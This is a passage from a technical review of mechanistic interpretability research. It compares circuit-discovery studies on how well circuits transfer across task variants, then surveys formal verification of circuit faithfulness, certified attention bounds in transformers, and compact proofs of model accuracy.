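The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, which is evident from its edges but not from its scores. It is as faithful as the separate circuits, but 28% of its edges occur in both of them, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

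The study then looked for the same problem within single tasks. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared 136 pairs of variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its faithfulness on the other variant was below that of the variant's own circuit by more than a margin for noise.

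| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In Qwen2.5, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

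The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap.

To find such differences without labels, the researchers grouped prompts by which edges seemed important for each, then searched for a circuit in each group. In all seven cases, the groups largely separated the two variants. The groups' circuits showed a clear division in faithfulness in four cases and a weaker one in a fifth. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

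### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands or, as a control, from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

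The circuits differed considerably. The overlap measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. In the largest model, the index averaged 0.37 for pairs of circuits from different bands and 0.39 for pairs from the same band, so nearly all the difference came from repeating the search on new prompts. Across the five models, the gap between the two averages ranged from 0.013 to 0.032.

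Next, they tested whether the edges found for only one band are specialised for that band. They started from the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. The average rise on the other bands was 81% as large as on the edges' own band in the smallest model and 97% as large in the largest, whereas specialised edges should have raised accuracy mainly on their own band. Only 1–2% of these edges reappeared when the search ran again. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

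This negative result is informative only if the tests can detect specialisation. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. They confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and their tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could have missed an accuracy advantage smaller than about 0.01 to 0.03.

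Evaluating circuits with every outgoing edge of each selected node, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. This looser evaluation makes circuits seem more faithful than they are and makes the differences between them hard to see.

### Components recur, neurons don't

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) represents each circuit as a set of nodes. It covers six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers used gradients to select the most important 10% of nodes. The task's circuit consists of the nodes selected for at least half the prompts. They did this once with heads and whole MLPs as nodes, and once with single MLP neurons.

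Consistency is the average share of a prompt's selected nodes that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is set to zero.

| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs therefore vary little across prompts, but they also vary little across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the other three is a head that mostly attends to the start of the text. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, except for the indirect object circuit, which had no effect on accuracy when ablated. But few of the neurons in these circuits recur from one prompt to the next. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.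 In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

The search method affected which heads and MLPs were in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits that the same method found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that two different methods found for the same task had an index of 0.23.

### Whether the findings conflict

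Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the three studies varied and measured.

| | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Bayat Makou and colleagues | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Wording, complexity, subject matter | Word frequency | Individual prompts, and the task |
| Parts of the circuit | Edges | Edges | Heads and MLPs, or neurons |
| Main test | Keep the circuit and try it on another variant | Keep the circuit and try it on another band | Delete the circuit and try another task |

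A consistency of 88.6% and a Jaccard index of 0.39 can both be right, because the same components can be joined by different edges. The scales also differ, since two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.39 share 56% of their edges.

The low specificity of component circuits is also consistent with the failure of an addition circuit on entity binding. Deleting MLPs that every task needs damages every task, so the deletion test doesn't distinguish the circuits. The addition circuit fails on entity binding because keeping only the edges that matter for addition removes edges that entity binding needs.

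The two studies of edges both tested copying and got consistent results. In one, all nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred in both directions. In the other, Bayat Makou and colleagues found one mechanism across word frequencies. A model can copy common and rare words in the same way, but a question about the eighth item in a list may require a different way of finding the answer.

The one-way transfers are harder to reconcile. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. By the standard of the data-driven study, this would probably count as a one-way transfer, and so as possible evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the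 edges in the circuits for more common words. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the circuits for more common words transferred better in four of the five models.

Size can't explain the 86 one-way transfers in the same way, because those comparisons used circuits with the same share of the model's edges. But fixing that share could have a similar effect if some variants need more edges than others. The study estimated its margin for noise by resampling the test prompts, so the margin also leaves out variation from rerunning the search. That variation accounted for nearly all the differences between the Pythia circuits. Running several searches on fresh prompts for each variant would show how many of the 86 transfers remain one-way.

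## Circuits proved faithful for every input in a region

The intervals in the previous section bound an average over random trials, so a circuit can have a high certified score and still fail on rare inputs. A proof can rule out such failures for a stated set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad and colleagues search for circuits that a program can prove faithful across a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount at each pixel.

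### Two guarantees

Let f(z) be the full network's output on input z, and let the complement of the circuit C be everything in the network outside C. Let f_C(z | α) be the output when C runs on z and the complement's activations are fixed at α. Let Z be the region and δ the largest acceptable error.

- Input robustness: |f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z, with one fixed choice of α.
- Patching robustness: |f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for each reference input x, and for every α that the complement produces when the full network runs on some input in Z.

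Input robustness extends zero or mean ablation from a list of inputs to every input in a region. Patching robustness extends resampling ablation by allowing the complement to take its values from any input in the region. In a combined guarantee, the input and the complement's values can vary independently.

For example, suppose a network has two neurons, n₁ = max(0, x) and n₂ = max(0, x − 0.9), and outputs n₁ + 10n₂. The region is 0 to 1, and δ is 0.5. The proposed circuit keeps n₁ and fixes n₂ at 0. It matches the network exactly on the inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Its error is 10n₂, which exceeds 0.5 only when x is above 0.95, so there is a 36% chance that 20 random draws from the region would all miss the failure.

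A neural network verifier takes a network, a constraint on its input and a description of an unacceptable output. It finds an input that leads to such an output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Verifiers take a single network, so Hadad and colleagues build one that contains both the original network and a copy with the complement fixed. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier searches for an input that makes their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the halves receive different inputs, and extra connections carry the complement's activations from the original into the copy.

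In the example, the verifier can start by bounding each neuron. Since x is at most 1, n₂ lies between 0 and 0.1, and the error lies between 0 and 1. These bounds neither prove the circuit faithful nor show that it fails, so the verifier splits the region at 0.9, where n₂ switches on. Below 0.9 the error is zero. Above 0.9 it is 10(x − 0.9), which reaches 1 at x = 1. The verifier therefore returns x = 1 as a counterexample. Verifiers also bound and split on larger networks, but each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases.

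A circuit can be input-robust without being patching-robust. If the circuit fixes n₂ at 0.05 instead of 0, its error never exceeds 0.5 anywhere in the region, so it is input-robust. But it is not patching-robust, because on the reference input 0.5, replacing n₂ with its value on input 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues add four definitions of minimality to the one in the indirect object study. They illustrate these definitions with a network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six nodes compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

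| Type | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one part it can't lose | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | It can't lose any single part | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts | v₁ |

All four examples give the right output on every possible input, although v₂ and v₄ compute x₂ differently from v₁. Proving faithfulness therefore doesn't identify a unique circuit either. Tan and colleagues make the same point about formal methods in general.

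The main search removes parts one at a time, as ACDC does, but keeps each removal only if the verifier proves the remaining circuit faithful. A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, it would have some part that the smaller one lacks. When the search tried to remove that part, the remaining circuit would still have included the smaller one, so it would have been faithful and the search would have removed the part.

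Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined guarantee is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the complement's values must contain the input region. Second, whenever two inputs from that larger region set different parts of the network, some single input from it must produce the same combination of values. The second condition is hard to meet, and even the two-neuron network violates it, because n₁ = 0.5 requires the input 0.5 and n₂ = 0.1 requires the input 1, so no single input produces both.

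To look for the smallest circuit overall, they find sets of parts whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each set. The size of the smallest collection that does so is a lower bound on circuit size, and if that collection is itself faithful, no smaller circuit exists. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, they tried sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier queries per image. Some circuits from the main search matched the lower bound.

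### Results on image networks

Three of the four networks classify images, one each for digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The researchers found at least 100 circuits per network, each for a group of three test images. For the classifiers, they measured error in the correct class's score. The comparison method ran the same search but checked δ only on the three images. Both methods set excluded parts to zero.

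| Network | Parts | Largest change per pixel | Circuit size, comparison | Circuit size, verified | Comparison circuits that were robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
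| Runways | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

The comparison search took less than half a second on average. It used no perturbed images, so the low robustness of its circuits is not surprising. A search that also tested random or adversarial perturbations would have been a fairer comparison.

Larger regions give stronger guarantees but larger circuits. When each pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05, the verified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the comparison circuits was robust. Robustness also depends on how faithfulness is measured. With the original pixel change of 0.01, 73% of the comparison circuits for digits were robust when they only had to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up.

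In the patching experiments, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were patching-robust. Verified circuits were about the same size, and on digits they were smaller, at 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. But the complement's values came from slightly perturbed versions of the same image, so they kept most of the information about it, whereas resampling from a different image would remove much more. As the region shrinks, even an empty circuit can pass, which happened once in the minimality experiment. The patching results are therefore weak evidence about whether the complement carries information that is necessary for the behaviour.

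### From image networks to transformers

The digit network has only 10,479 parameters. Transformers are harder to verify, partly because they are larger and partly because attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by values. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower claims, for example that a head attends most to the same token under every small change to the token embeddings.

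Their method describes the possible activations with polynomials in shared variables, which preserves the relation between queries and keys. It also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. If the first weight is 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, because the third is at least 0.2. Without the sum constraint, the bounds would allow the first two to tie at 0.5.

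Zhang and colleagues retested two duplicate token heads from the indirect object circuit on 60 sentences. When each embedding coordinate could change by up to 0.0005, they certified a stable attention target for head 0.10 on every sentence, but for head 0.1 on only one. When the limit was 0.002, they couldn't certify either head on any sentence. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the target changes, because the bounds may be too loose.

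They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another. The regions therefore contain no other sentences, and the certificates don't show whether the heads do the same job on different text.

The bounds loosen with depth and width. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the method certified 70% of attention targets, and attacks failed to change 73%, so the true figure lies between them. In the second layer, the figures were 48% and 78%. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they were 41% and 91%, even with smaller perturbations. Each example there took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a sampled estimate of its approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor.

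In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead changed the model to make it easier to verify. The largest verified circuit closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit has three edges, from the embedding through the first MLP and head 7.11 to the output, much like the string-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model. Somani trained the model with piecewise-linear attention weights and activation functions, removed its normalisation, and replaced the head's learned attention pattern with a short program.

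The proof covers 1,280 prompts and took 67 seconds. It shows that the circuit always chooses the right quotation mark, that it ignores irrelevant content, and that each edge is necessary on 640 of the prompts. It also shows that the answer stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual stream. Running the circuit on all the prompts would be enough to check its answers, but not this last claim, which covers infinitely many cases.

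These results apply to the rebuilt model. Without the two heads that Somani replaced with programs, that model still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so it has another way to reach the answer. Earlier attempts to find an exact circuit in the model with its learned attention failed. A 17-edge circuit chosen on 768 prompts made one mistake on 512 new ones. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts included all 144 heads.

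### Explanations that shorten a proof

An older approach judges an explanation by how much it helps to prove something about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest possible proof.

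A compact proof replaces this with a smaller computation and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever its weights are. A wrong explanation of the model may therefore give a bound too low to be useful, but the bound still holds. The proof's length is the amount of computation it needs, and the bound's tightness is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a tight bound.

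In these models, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. One uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so proving the model correct on a sequence only requires checking related sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Shorter proofs avoid checking all such triples by assuming the worst case for some of the numbers.

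| Proof | Operations, approximately | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| No check of every triple | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proofs assume that every unexplained part takes the value that hurts the model most, as if an adversary had chosen the ablation. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 − 1 = −1. The better of the two 2²¹ proofs reduces this error by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising each.

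Approximation errors are harder to bound tightly when they pass through several steps. The matrix that determines attention is nearly a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, so approximating the whole matrix loses little. Approximating each matrix that goes into it would take less computation, but the proof must then cover the case where the small errors combine in the worst possible way. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy bound trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

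They also found that models whose attention matrix was closer to a single pattern got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. This supports using tightness to measure an explanation's faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any mechanistic explanation because it measures both accuracy and simplicity.

### Follow-ups to compact proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of one-hidden-layer networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. It then computes an upper bound on the difference between the idealised network and the real one. If the margin is larger than this bound,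 the real network must also be right.

Using their explanation, Wu and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They proved nothing for about half the networks, many of which did not fit the explanation. An explanation from earlier work gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. Causal interventions had not exposed the gaps in that earlier explanation. When Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which it could not be true, the results still tended to support it.

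They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation but a trivial bound only weak evidence against it, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also describe a related result from *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which bounds a network's error in linear time by treating its neurons as computing an approximate integral.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. Let eₗ be the bound on the crosscoder's error at layer l, Kₗ the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ the new error at that layer. Then

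eₗ = Kₗeₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the error bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, over 1,000 times the error from a single layer. In practice, the method gave useful bounds within one MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter story model, but not for a whole model.

Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. That reduces one source of error, but the proof still has to cover the worst way the remaining errors could combine. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, as work on heuristic estimators tries to do, but the result would not be a proof.
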